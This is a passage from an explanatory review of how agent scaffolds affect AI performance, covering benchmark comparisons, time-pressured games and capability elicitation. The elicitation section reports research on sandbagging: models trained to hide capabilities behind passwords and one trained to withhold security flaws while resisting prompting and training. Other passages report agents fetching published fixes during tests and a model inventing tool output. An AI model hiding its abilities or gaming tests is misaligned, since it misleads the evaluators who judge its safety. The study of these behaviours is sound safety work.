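*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li et al., 2026) measured this effect in six types of game, including Snake, Tetris and a version of Super Mario. The models received text descriptions, so vision played no part. GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, took about 19 seconds to respond. Jev, a small model that only chooses from a list of actions, took about half a second. When the games paused for each decision, GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51.

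Even short delays can be fatal. In one game of Snake, a decision like Jev's has to arrive within 667 milliseconds, the time between two moves. One response took 824 milliseconds, so the snake moved down before it turned left. The turn was safe when the model chose it, but after the extra move it led to a collision.

But speed alone isn't enough. No model in the main comparison averaged more than 16.62, although most responded in under a second. *Orak* (2025) found something similar in the strategy game StarCraft. At the easy level, all three models it tested got perfect scores when the game paused, but only GPT-4o did so in real time. GPT-4o took 27 seconds per step, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini took 20 but did worse. At the hard level, every model scored zero in real time.

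One solution is to run a fast model and a slow one side by side. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) describes such a system, AgileThinker, which did better than either approach alone as the games became harder and faster. Pan and colleagues instead did the slow thinking between games. GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tried other moves in paused games and wrote instructions, which Jev then followed without further help. After two rounds, Jev's average had risen from 13.51 to 24.19.

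The practice was essential to Jev's improvement. When GPT-6.1-sol wrote instructions from the records of failed games alone, Jev's average after one round was 13.08, no better than before. When it could also test its ideas and see how Jev performed with them, the average was 19.35. The tested instructions seem to have helped because they contained findings from new trials, which neither model had at the start.

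*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) trains a model to decide when to stop thinking and act, without using a scaffold. In the games tested, the trained model held up better than the alternatives as time pressure increased. The experiments used one model with 4 billion weights and measured time in tokens rather than seconds. The training also required control over the speed of the game, which is not possible in the physical world.

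## How much does the scaffold change what the strongest agents can do?

Commercial agents combine most of the components described so far, including repeated calls, instructions, tools and memory. Researchers measure what a particular combination contributes by running the same model on the same tasks in two scaffolds and comparing the results. The published gaps range from undetectable to more than 40 percentage points.

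### Comparing scaffolds fairly

Suppose scaffold A solves 50 tasks out of 100 and scaffold B solves 46. They may have solved the same 46, with A solving four more, or A alone may have solved 14 tasks and B alone ten. Only the tasks that just one scaffold solved help show which is better, so we can check how often fair coin tosses would split those tasks at least as unevenly. They would do so 12.5% of the time for four to none and 54% of the time for 14 to ten, so neither result would be good evidence that A is better.

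Because models choose their tokens partly at random, the same model in the same scaffold can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared this variation with the effects of switching scaffolds and switching models. They ran seven models in three coding scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported software faults, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. Among the 45 hardest tasks, a repeat typically changed the outcome of 13%. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%.

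A fair comparison of scaffolds must keep everything else the same. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares scaffolds on medical tasks, uses the same tasks, exact model version, serving setup, context window size and deadline for each scaffold. It lets prompts, tool formats and stopping rules differ because they are part of the scaffold.

A comparison between scaffolds can still mislead if one uses more compute or if a developer tuned one on the test tasks. *Doc2Harness* (2026) points out a mix of these problems in work where a model revises a scaffold after seeing how it performs, because the extra search alone could produce the gain.

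Technical faults can also spoil results. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding test with 642 tasks, two scaffolds gave the agent a different version of a program from the one the grader used, which spoiled 13 runs. Internet access can be a bigger problem. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published repair from the web in 71% of their attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs and cut off access.

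Companies that sell scaffolds also have an interest in the result. Liu and Han mention a vendor that advertises a 2.4-point gain over Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the vendor's own model. They also cite a study in which ten runs of an unchanged system differed by up to six points.

### Coding agents

Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, tested the common assumption that a model works best in its own developer's scaffold. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each ran in their developer's scaffold and in deepagents, a neutral scaffold that works with models from many companies. Of the 80 tasks, 61 came from private software projects and 19 from recent programming contests, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

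| Tasks solved (%) | Developer's scaffold | Neutral scaffold | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all tasks | 48.8 | 50.0 | −1.25 (−10.0 to +7.5) |
| Opus 4.8, software projects | 37.7 | 46.7 | −9.0 (−17.2 to −0.8) |
| Opus 4.8, contests | 84.2 | 60.5 | +23.7 (+2.6 to +44.7) |
| GPT-5.5, all tasks | 55.6 | 54.4 | +1.25 (−4.4 to +6.9) |

Neither average shows an advantage, though the intervals allow differences of several points in either direction. For Opus 4.8, the average also combines opposite effects on contest problems and on the other tasks. If half of the tasks had been contest problems, Anthropic's scaffold would have led by about seven points. Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the results, so it needs a new test, but randomly shuffling the task labels produced a contrast this large only 0.3% of the time. GPT-5.5 solved every contest problem with both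 scaffolds.

The tasks weren't a random sample either. Arjmandi first ran 256 tasks and kept all 24 on which the two developers' systems disagreed, then filled the remaining places with tasks that both had solved or both had failed. Time limits may also have affected the result. With Opus 4.8, deepagents reached the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 runs, while Anthropic's scaffold reached it in one. Arjmandi graded whatever the agent had written by then, and 11 of the 32 unfinished runs passed.

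Liu and Han test more scaffolds and a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Their simplest scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a command line and almost nothing else. Claude Code and OpenCode add long instructions, tools for searching and editing files, and automatic summaries when the conversation gets too long. The table shows four of the seven models. Where a model ran more than once in a scaffold, the number is an average.

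| Tasks solved out of the 45 hardest | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 10.5 | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20.5 | 19.0 | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.5 | 20.5 | 27.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |

No scaffold was best for every model, and Opus 5.5's results in the three scaffolds were within two tasks of each other. On 391 easier tasks, Opus 5.5 solved 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent and 93.4% in OpenCode. Any real lead for Claude Code on these easier tasks is probably under four percentage points.

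Liu and Han also tested altered versions of Claude Code on the 45 hardest tasks. Whether they removed its editing tools, removed its command line, or went back to a release from a year earlier, the slightly older Claude Opus 5 scored within one task of its usual result. The model apparently found another way to do the same work.

Some pairings did differ by more than chance would explain. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other scaffolds by eight to nine points on the larger set of tasks. The model's responses sometimes hit the output length limit. Claude Code then asked the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. A larger limit seemed to help, but the evidence was inconclusive. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks and by less than two on the others.

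Scaffolds affected cost more consistently. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, without a detectable gain in tasks solved. A simple scaffold isn't always the cheapest, because the model may take more steps with it. On the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and it used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent.

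Other recent tests mostly found similar results. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for differences between the three models and 0.3% for differences between the three scaffolds. The model's share would probably have been larger if the models had been less alike. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on designing mechanical parts from text and engineering drawings. The model scored 3.08 points higher with Claude Code than with mini-SWE-agent, with an interval from −1.15 to +7.31.

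*SWE-Nexus* (2026) found a larger gap on long software tasks. Opus 4.8 fully solved 37.8% of them in Claude Code and 29.7% in OpenCode. A gap that size can change which model looks best, and in a third scaffold, Cline, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 tied for first.

These comparisons measure the effect of replacing one working scaffold with another, not the total contribution of scaffolding, because even mini-SWE-agent lets the model read files, change them and run tests. A model that could only write text in reply to the bug report would have none of these abilities. A command line seems to give a strong coding model most of what a scaffold can add, and the model works out the rest.

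### What the large gaps consist of

Two benchmarks show much bigger effects. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose agents on 350 software bugs in eight groups of programming languages. These agents weren't built for such tests, so each needs an adapter, software that passes it the task and collects its answer. The agent OpenClaw, running the model GLM 5.1, solved 19.3% of the tasks with a bare adapter and 71.2% with the full one.

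The bare adapter required the model to write its repair as a patch, a text format that lists every changed line with its position. A wrong line number or a missing line ending can make a patch unusable, and 69.1% of the patches could not be applied. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the software worked out the changes. About 62% of the bare adapter's usable patches fixed the fault, not far below 71.2%. The model could evidently repair the software in many cases where it couldn't describe the repair in the required format.

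This 52-point gap is separate from the benchmark's comparison of seven scaffolds, all of which used the full adapter. An earlier version of the benchmark reported a 27.4-point spread between scaffolds on one model, and other papers still quote that figure. The September 2026 version reports spreads of 10.2, 24.3 and 10.2 points for its three models, each based on the average of three runs.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven scaffolds with ten models on office and software work, such as updating records and preparing reports. Across 274 general tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 points for the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B. On a separate set of 26 tasks that involved images or other media, Kimi-K3 scored 28.1 with the Codex scaffold and 72.7 with OpenClaw.

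In *Claw-SWE-Bench* and on the general tasks in *Harness-Bench*, much of the spread comes from one or two scaffolds. The table shows the spread without them. For *Claw-SWE-Bench*, it excludes GenericAgent, which came last with every model, and a scaffold derived from it. For *Harness-Bench*, it excludes Goose and Nanobot, which had the lowest overall scores.

| Gap between best and worst scaffold (points) | All seven | Without the two weakest |
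|---|---|---|
| *Claw-SWE-Bench*, GLM 5.1 | 10.2 | 4.4 |
| *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Qwen 3.6-flash | 24.3 | 10.3 |
| *Claw-SWE-Bench*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10.2 | 5.6 |
| *Harness-Bench*, Qwen3.8-27B | 39.2 | 6.8 |
| *Harness-Bench*, Kimi-K3 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| *Harness-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.6 | 3.3 |

Without the weakest scaffolds, the choice among the rest usually makes a difference of a few points, and the very large gaps depend on particular failures. The smaller gaps aren't a fairer estimate of how much scaffolds matter, because dropping the weakest scaffolds can never widen a gap.

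GenericAgent may have done worse partly because it used less compute. Its designers aimed to save tokens, and it cost between a fifth and two-fifths as much to run as Hermes Agent, the most successful scaffold. The derived scaffold, which a model had revised automatically, did better than the original on all three models. But the revision used feedback from the same 350 tasks, so this isn't evidence that it would do better on new ones.

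Goose and Qwen3.8-27B work badly together. Qwen kept requesting tools called "read" or "read_file", which Goose doesn't have, while other models in Goose opened text files from the command line. In 261 runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen made 69 requests for missing tools on 33 tasks. These mistakes can't account for the whole gap, since most tasks had none. In some runs, Qwen found another way to read the files and worked out the main decisions, but never wrote the documents the task asked for.

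When a conversation grows too long, a scaffold can shorten it by replacing old material with a notice. In 38 of 237 runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the scaffold Nanobot replaced tool results before the model had seen them. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Nanobot cost almost three times as much as OpenClaw and performed worse.

Yao and colleagues ran each combination of model and scaffold only once, so they can't tell how much of the smaller gaps is run-to-run variation. To test whether models benefit from different scaffolds, they picked the best scaffold for each model on some tasks and tested the choice on others. Compared with using one scaffold for all the models, this made almost no difference to the average score, but it raised the share of tasks completed in every detail by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points.

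### Using a computer

Some scaffolds give the model a different way to act. *MacAgentBench* (2026) contains 676 tasks in ordinary Mac software. Some agents see only screenshots and control a mouse and keyboard. Others can also use a command line, write scripts and consult ready-made skills, the written procedures described earlier. *MacAgentBench* reports that scaffold design and added skills each significantly affected performance.

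To add an appointment to a calendar through the screen, a model has to find the right buttons and fields and click them accurately. With a skill for the calendar program, it might only need to fill in a title and a time in a prewritten command. When a skill like this raises a score, much of the credit belongs to the person who wrote it, as with the ready-made commands for robots.

Training can reduce the need for such help. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a model trained to use computers. It solved 69.2% of the *MacAgentBench* tasks with only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, even though it received no credit under the official scoring for any of the 12 tasks involving clocks. A model that has learned to work from the screen can therefore do most of these tasks without a command line or ready-made skills.

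### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual games without instructions. The agent must work out the rules by trial and error, and its score depends on how many levels it finishes and how many actions it needs compared with people. A procedure written for a familiar program is of little use here, so one might expect the scaffold to matter less than in office work.

Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, found that the scaffold still mattered a good deal. The same model at the same reasoning setting scored 8 to 26 points higher with a scaffold designed for the games tested than with a general one.

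In the general scaffold, a simple control script gives OpenAI's Codex agent a description of the game and tells it to continue until it finishes. In a modified version, called stop-and-report, only the instruction is different:

1. The script tells Codex to keep working while it is confident, and to stop and report any problem or uncertainty.
2. When Codex stops, the script doesn't read the report or give any advice about the game.
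3. The script reminds Codex of the goal, suggests rereading the description if necessary, and tells it to carry on.

Rodionov also tested two scaffolds with help specific to ARC-AGI-3. The first was stop-and-report plus a script that restarts a level after the agent loses. The second organised the history by level and attempt, restarted lost levels and required the model to keep a written account of how the game works. Neither contained rules or solutions for any game. The general agent already had information on when to restart and could organise its notes in the same way.

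The table gives the average score on the 25 public games, with the number of tokens used in brackets, in millions and weighted roughly by price. "High", "xhigh" and "max" are settings for how much the model reasons.

| Score in % (cost) | Original instruction | Stop-and-report | With automatic restarts | Fully specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 (9.4) | 34.9 (14.2) | 45.9 (42.2) | 53.2 (64.1) |
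| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 50.5 (16.1) | 52.4 (20.2) | 61.4 (45.5) | 71.1 (63.6) |
| GPT-5.6-sol, xhigh | 70.8 (16.3) | 77.3 (16.6) | 84.6 (18.4) | 92.2 (27.0) |
| GPT-5.6-sol, max | 89.6 (15.3) | 91.0 (18.0) | 93.3 (18.9) | 97.9 (26.3) |

Stop-and-report raised the score by 1.4 to 7.3 points and the cost by 2% to 52%. It also helped beyond the games that inspired it, in seven of eight comparisons on AGI Maze, a set of mazes that wasn't used to choose the instruction. On Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks, the changes ranged from −1.5 to +2.25 points, with no clear direction.

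The specialised scaffold did best in every row. It added no facts about the games and no new tools, so the models must have been able to play better than they did in the general scaffold. They seem to have had a hidden capability, since they had the relevant information but often didn't use it well. However, the specialised scaffold also used more tokens, and Rodionov's experiments can't separate the effect of better organisation from that of more reasoning.

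A newer model without the specialised scaffold scored almost the same as an older model with it. GPT-5.5 at the "xhigh" setting scored 71.1% in the scaffold, while GPT-5.6-sol at the same setting scored 70.8% with the original instruction, at about a quarter of the token cost.

Practice didn't reliably help either. In another test, the agent solved seven practice labyrinths with open maps before it attempted the real one. GPT-5.5 did worse with practice than without it, at both settings and with both instructions. Practice helped GPT-5.6-sol at "xhigh", but at "max" it helped with one instruction and hurt slightly with the other.

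### Do stronger models need less scaffolding?

If scaffolds mostly make up for weaknesses in the model, their benefit should shrink as models improve. Some comparisons support this. In *Harness-Bench*, models with higher average scores varied less across scaffolds. The rank correlation between average score and spread was −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B. Part of this correlation is a statistical artifact, because a scaffold that fails badly with one model both lowers that model's average and widens its spread.

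*ANCHOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents respect the constraints of a project, gives a cleaner comparison within one family of models. On one of its measures, the small GPT-5.4-Mini scored 58.5% in OpenCode and 30.8% in Cline, a gap of 27.7 points, while the gap for the larger GPT-5.4 was 2.9 points.

The main contrary evidence comes from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026). Starace preregistered the prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, then tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, with three attempts at each question. One scaffold was a basic loop of reasoning and acting, another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model plan before acting.

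The prediction failed. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from the more structured scaffolds. The predicted pattern appeared only on the easier questions, and only in one version of the analysis. The division of labour that helped the Anthropic models did not help Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5, so a model's family predicted its response to scaffolding better than its strength did.

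These findings may conflict less than they seem to. A strong model has little to gain from a scaffold on tasks it can already do. On harder tasks, it may be able to use an elaborate scaffold that a weaker model can't, because planning and review steps help only if the model makes good plans and notices real mistakes.

In Rodionov's results, the specialised scaffold's benefit shrank with the stronger model when measured in points, but grew as a share of the remaining distance to 100%. Its lead over stop-and-report was about 18 points with GPT-5.5 at both settings, 15 points with GPT-5.6-sol at "xhigh" and seven points at "max". But GPT-5.6-sol also had less left to gain, and the scaffold closed 66% and 76% of the remaining gap, compared with 28% and 39% with GPT-5.5.

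The better measure depends on the question. With the stronger model, the scaffold adds less on a random game but matters more for whether the system can finish the last few levels. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score of the ten models in *Harness-Bench*, and that score varied little between scaffolds, but the share of tasks it completed in every detail ranged from 23.0% to 32.1%.

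### Training models for their scaffolds

A scaffold can also lose its advantage because developers train the next model to do what the scaffold did. The models that learned to use a code interpreter are one example, and *Qwen-CUA* may be another. Training inside a particular scaffold can have the narrower effect of teaching a model the habits and tool names that work in that scaffold.

*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes results from Polar, a system that applies reinforcement learning to a model while it works inside an existing scaffold. Training added 22.6 points in Codex but only 0.6 points for the same model in Qwen Code, a scaffold from the model's own developer that it had presumably already learned to use. Training could largely remove the model's difficulties in Codex, so they probably came more from the unfamiliar scaffold than from a lack of programming ability.

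This kind of training can also make a model less flexible. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one scaffold scored up to 29 points lower in another, while the models they started from varied much less. Comparing a model's performance in the scaffold it was trained with and in an unfamiliar one may therefore partly measure the effect of that training. The largest commercial models show little sign of this problem in coding. Opus 5.5 did almost as well in mini-SWE-agent as in Claude Code, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 hardest tasks in DeepSeek's own scaffold and 19 to 23 in the others.

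Anthropic and OpenAI may have trained their models on records from many scaffolds, which would explain why changing the scaffold affects these models so little, but none of these studies had access to the training data. Liu and Han also cite a study of 35 successive releases of one coding scaffold. With the model fixed, later releases brought no significant gain and used nearly twice as many tokens. Training can't always reproduce the full benefit of a scaffold, though. When Gai and colleagues trained student models of the same size, the students learned only part of what chained calls had achieved.

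## How can an evaluator tell a missing capability from a hidden one?

If an agent successfully repairs a piece of software, the evaluator knows that the system can do it, but a hundred failures show only that a particular combination of prompt, tools and budget didn't work. Nobody can try every prompt, so a finding that a model lacks a capability always depends on what the evaluator tried.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish having a capability from showing it. On their account, a model has a capability if it performs well under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability itself. For translating single French words, a prompt telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one containing a French–English dictionary is not. If a reasonable prompt works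 but an evaluator doesn't know it, the capability is hidden from that evaluator, though perhaps not from others.

### When the budget is too small

The simplest reason a model might fail at a task it can do is that it ran out of tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six ran in the same simple scaffold, which summarised old material when the context filled up and let the model submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, the scaffold also gave the model feedback on whether each answer was correct.

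| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

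On the first two tests, an evaluator who kept to the usual budget would have counted some problems as beyond the models when the models only needed longer. The FrontierMath figure comes from just 12 problems, and the gain varied a good deal between models. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, so these scores are close to coverage. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it wasn't.

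A useful check is whether the score is still rising when the budget runs out. If y(B) is the score at a budget of B tokens, McFadyen and colleagues calculate

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

which is the gain, in points, that a tenfold increase in budget would bring if the trend continued. A score that rises from 40% at five million tokens to 43% at ten million gives a g of about 10. McFadyen and colleagues treat anything under 1 as nearly flat. By that standard, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at ten million tokens, so their remaining failures there are poor evidence of missing capabilities. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while newer ones mostly kept improving, so a small budget underestimates the newer models most.

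A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but the scaffold may be the cause. For example, more tokens won't help a model that needs a tool the scaffold doesn't provide.

### Capabilities hidden on purpose

With an ordinary model, nobody knows whether a failed search for a capability missed something. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built models in which they knew the answer, because they had hidden the capability themselves. Their programming experiment went like this:

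1. They took a capable model, DeepSeek-Coder with 7 billion weights, and a much weaker one, Pythia-1B.
2. They trained the capable model to write good programs when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate Pythia's poor ones when it didn't.
3. They tried to recover the good performance without using the password.

They did the same for competition mathematics, for explaining errors in programs, and for MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions.

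On tasks with long answers, light fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model so little to learn from. The capability also came back in areas the examples didn't cover. Training on one branch of mathematics recovered performance in the others, sometimes even when each area had its own password.

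The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a mediocre model, Llama-7B, the locked model outperformed Llama-7B but often did far worse than it could with the password. An evaluator with only poor examples will therefore underestimate a model. Evaluators are likely to be in this position when the model is better at the task than they are.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where an evaluator can grade answers but can't write good ones. It recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining errors, but did much worse in mathematics. The locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which almost never solves the math problems, so there were hardly any correct attempts to reward.

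These models were not designed to resist clever prompts, so they are a poor test of prompting. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) created a harder test by training a 35-billion-parameter model to report security flaws that a weaker model could also find and withhold those it couldn't. At first, the weaker model could draw out the withheld flaws with several rounds of prompting, and a little training on unrelated text also revealed them. After further training against both methods, the model resisted prompting and partly resisted training, but its private reasoning still named the flaws.

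Finke and colleagues point out that a method's success is weak evidence of its quality if the model's hidden capabilities are easy to elicit. They also checked the model's private reasoning, because hiding a capability can damage it. If the correct answer no longer appears anywhere, the low score may mean that the ability is gone, in which case failing to recover it doesn't count against the method.

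It is uncertain how far these results apply to models that nobody has locked. A real model may fail to show a capability for reasons more complicated than a missing password. The experimenters had also trained the strong behaviour shortly before hiding it, which probably made it easier to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues tested for this with tiny models that had the lock from the start of training. Unlocking these took two to four times as many examples, though still not many.

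*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) gives a similar warning about its own successes with training. It used only ten models and one testing team, too few to estimate how often such methods work. Hidden capabilities also seem to arise without anyone planting them. For example, Wang and colleagues raised Mistral's mathematics score by adding recorded activations. In such cases, though, nobody knows how much remains hidden.

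### Four tests on one agent

When a system succeeds, four tests can help separate the model's abilities from those of the other components. Suppose a company's agent diagnoses pump faults from long sensor logs. Its scaffold has a code interpreter, a search tool for the manuals and a checklist that an engineer wrote. The company tries several versions on 400 past cases, so each score has a margin of error of up to five percentage points either way.

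| Set-up | Correct diagnoses (%) |
|---|---|
| Model alone, short answer | 20 |
| Model alone, with as many tokens as the agent | 30 |
| Full agent | 70 |
| Agent without interpreter | 40 |
| Agent without manual search | 68 |
| Agent without checklist | 67 |
| Agent without manual search or checklist | 45 |
| Weaker model alone, short answer | 5 |
| Weaker model in the full scaffold | 30 |
| Model alone, short answer, another maker's pumps | 18 |
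| Full agent, another maker's pumps | 50 |
| Fine-tuned model alone, with as many tokens as the agent | 45 |

Evaluators usually start by removing one component of the scaffold at a time. Removing the interpreter lowers the score by 30 points, while removing either the manual search or the checklist barely changes it. But removing both the search and the checklist lowers it by 25 points, perhaps because each contains the list of fault codes and the agent can manage with either. Removing only one component at a time will miss a contribution that two of them share.

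The loss of 30 points shows that the agent relies on the interpreter, but the model may still be able to do the calculations in writing. The company could test this by removing the interpreter, instructing the model to write out every step and giving it ten times as many tokens. If the score returns to 65%, the model had the ability and the interpreter only reduced the number of tokens it needed. If the score stays near 40%, the ability is missing within that budget. The company should also delete any mention of the interpreter from the prompt. Otherwise the model may make up the interpreter's output, as one of Cheng and colleagues' models did, and the score will fall for a reason unrelated to calculation.

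Another test keeps the scaffold and swaps in a weaker model. Here the weaker model scores 30%, more than the stronger one does alone with a short answer, so the scaffold must contain a good part of the method. The stronger model scores 40 points higher in the same scaffold, so it contributes a good deal too. If the two had scored about the same, the scaffold would probably be solving most of the problem itself, as in the theory-of-mind scaffolds where code answered nearly every question, though the weaker model might also be just as good at the one thing the scaffold leaves to it.

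Weak models often fail because of problems such as badly formed answers, which the scaffolds studied by Qian and colleagues guarded against. So if the weaker model had stayed at 5%, that wouldn't by itself have shown that the scaffold only brings out abilities of the stronger one. An evaluator should count how many runs ended in a request that the scaffold couldn't read, because more than a few would mean that the swap mostly tested formatting.

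The company should also try tasks that the scaffold's author never saw. On another maker's pumps, with that maker's manuals available to search, the agent's lead over the model alone falls from 50 points to 32. That 18-point difference may have come from a checklist written with the first maker's faults in mind. Or the new cases may be harder. The model alone does about as well as before, but it solves only the easiest fifth of the cases, so its score is little evidence of how hard the rest are.

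Scaffolds that lead public rankings often include knowledge of the test tasks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. The leading scaffolds often had separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again. They also tended to provide more tools or more compute, so the 29-point gap isn't due to knowledge of the benchmark alone. A poor result on new tasks may also be temporary, since an engineer might adapt the checklist to the new pumps in an afternoon.

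The last comparison is with a lightly fine-tuned model that has the same amount of computing as the agent. Suppose the agent uses 200,000 tokens per case. Without fine-tuning, the model scores 30% on its own with that many tokens, so ten points of the agent's gain may require only more computing. After training on 50 worked diagnoses, the model scores 45%. But the training also uses computing. If it used as much as 20 million tokens of ordinary use, that adds 50,000 tokens per case over 400 cases, and a strictly equal comparison would leave the fine-tuned model only 150,000 tokens per case.

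Fifty examples can't teach a model much about pumps in general, so the 15-point gain from training probably reflects an ability the model already had but wasn't using. But the examples could teach it some fault codes that reappear in the test. The company can check this by scoring only the test cases whose codes appear in none of the examples. If the model improves on those too, as the password-locked models did in areas outside their examples, the case for a hidden capability is much stronger.

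The fine-tuned model still trails the agent by 25 points, and the cause is harder to identify. The examples may have been poor or too few. The model may also lack the capacity to reproduce what the scaffold does, as Gai and colleagues concluded about their same-size student models.

For this agent, the interpreter best explains the remaining gap, because the fine-tuned model, which has no interpreter, scores about the same as the agent does without one. The natural next test would be to give the fine-tuned model the interpreter too. If it then matched the agent, the manuals and the checklist would be adding little that light training couldn't.

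### Earlier attempts to measure the gain

In 2024 METR, which tests what AI agents can do, compared the effect of further training with that of better scaffolds. It ran GPT-4 on 195 moderately difficult tasks, such as fixing a server or building a simple web service, using up to 500,000 tokens per task.

In METR's simplest scaffold, a version of GPT-4 trained only to predict text succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after training it to follow instructions and updating it further, succeeded on 30%. METR then added more tools and had a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, choose among eight possible actions at each step. This raised the success rate to 38%, an increase small enough to be due to chance. Two popular public scaffolds did worse than METR's simplest one.

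METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to get dramatically more out of a model that has already had good training as an agent. Its techniques were limited, and it could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service. The raw model's 5% score can't support a claim about missing capabilities, because METR spent only a day or two on that model's prompts and thought that better ones probably existed.

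Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for such gains. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing C reaches a certain score when someone adds a scaffold, a tool or some fine-tuning. If a model without the addition would have needed C′ to reach the same score, then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

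"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" rates each addition to a model by its gain, which is how many times more training computing would produce the same improvement. In one example, a model with 6 billion weights wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a trained verifier chose one. It outscored a version with 175 billion weights that had no verifier and had taken about 26 times as much computing to train, so the verifier's gain was more than 26. Most of the additions the paper reviewed had gains above 5. Any fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the computing used for the original training, though running the system sometimes took a hundred times more computing than running the model alone.

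Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's experiments, often with only two models to compare. They estimated a ratio of 1.2 million for one mathematics benchmark, but doubt their method worked properly there. The ratio also grows very large whenever bigger models barely improve on a test, even if the addition helps only a little.

The unit cannot be applied to the additions that are most clearly new. No amount of extra training on text would let DeepSeek-R1 take in a photograph, so C′ has no value for its perceiver. Davidson and colleagues say the same of agents that run code or browse the web, since no bare model can do either. They suggest comparing agents with each other instead, but little data for this existed in 2023.

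Much more evidence is available now, though the later studies report results in percentage points at a stated budget, not as equivalent amounts of training. Most recent comparisons of working coding scaffolds found small differences, as METR did.

### A better scaffold after release

Safety evaluators need to know whether a model that fails a test lacks the capability or is hiding it, because people keep using the model after the test. A developer may release a model after finding that it can't carry out a cyberattack, and a year later someone may run the same weights in a better scaffold. If the capability was only hidden, a new prompt or a few training examples may be enough to expose it. A missing capability isn't always safer than a hidden one. If the model lacked only exact calculation, anyone with a code interpreter can supply it.

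The European *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose models, defines elicitation as work that helps measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the company expects customers to use it. Companies may need to vary the scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning, prompts and amount of computing, among other things.

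Companies can comply with the EU's AI Act by following the code or by another route. The European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The institute's *AI Act Documents* reports that the drafters assumed the duties would fall on only about 5 to 15 companies. Most people who build scaffolds for a released model would therefore not have these duties.

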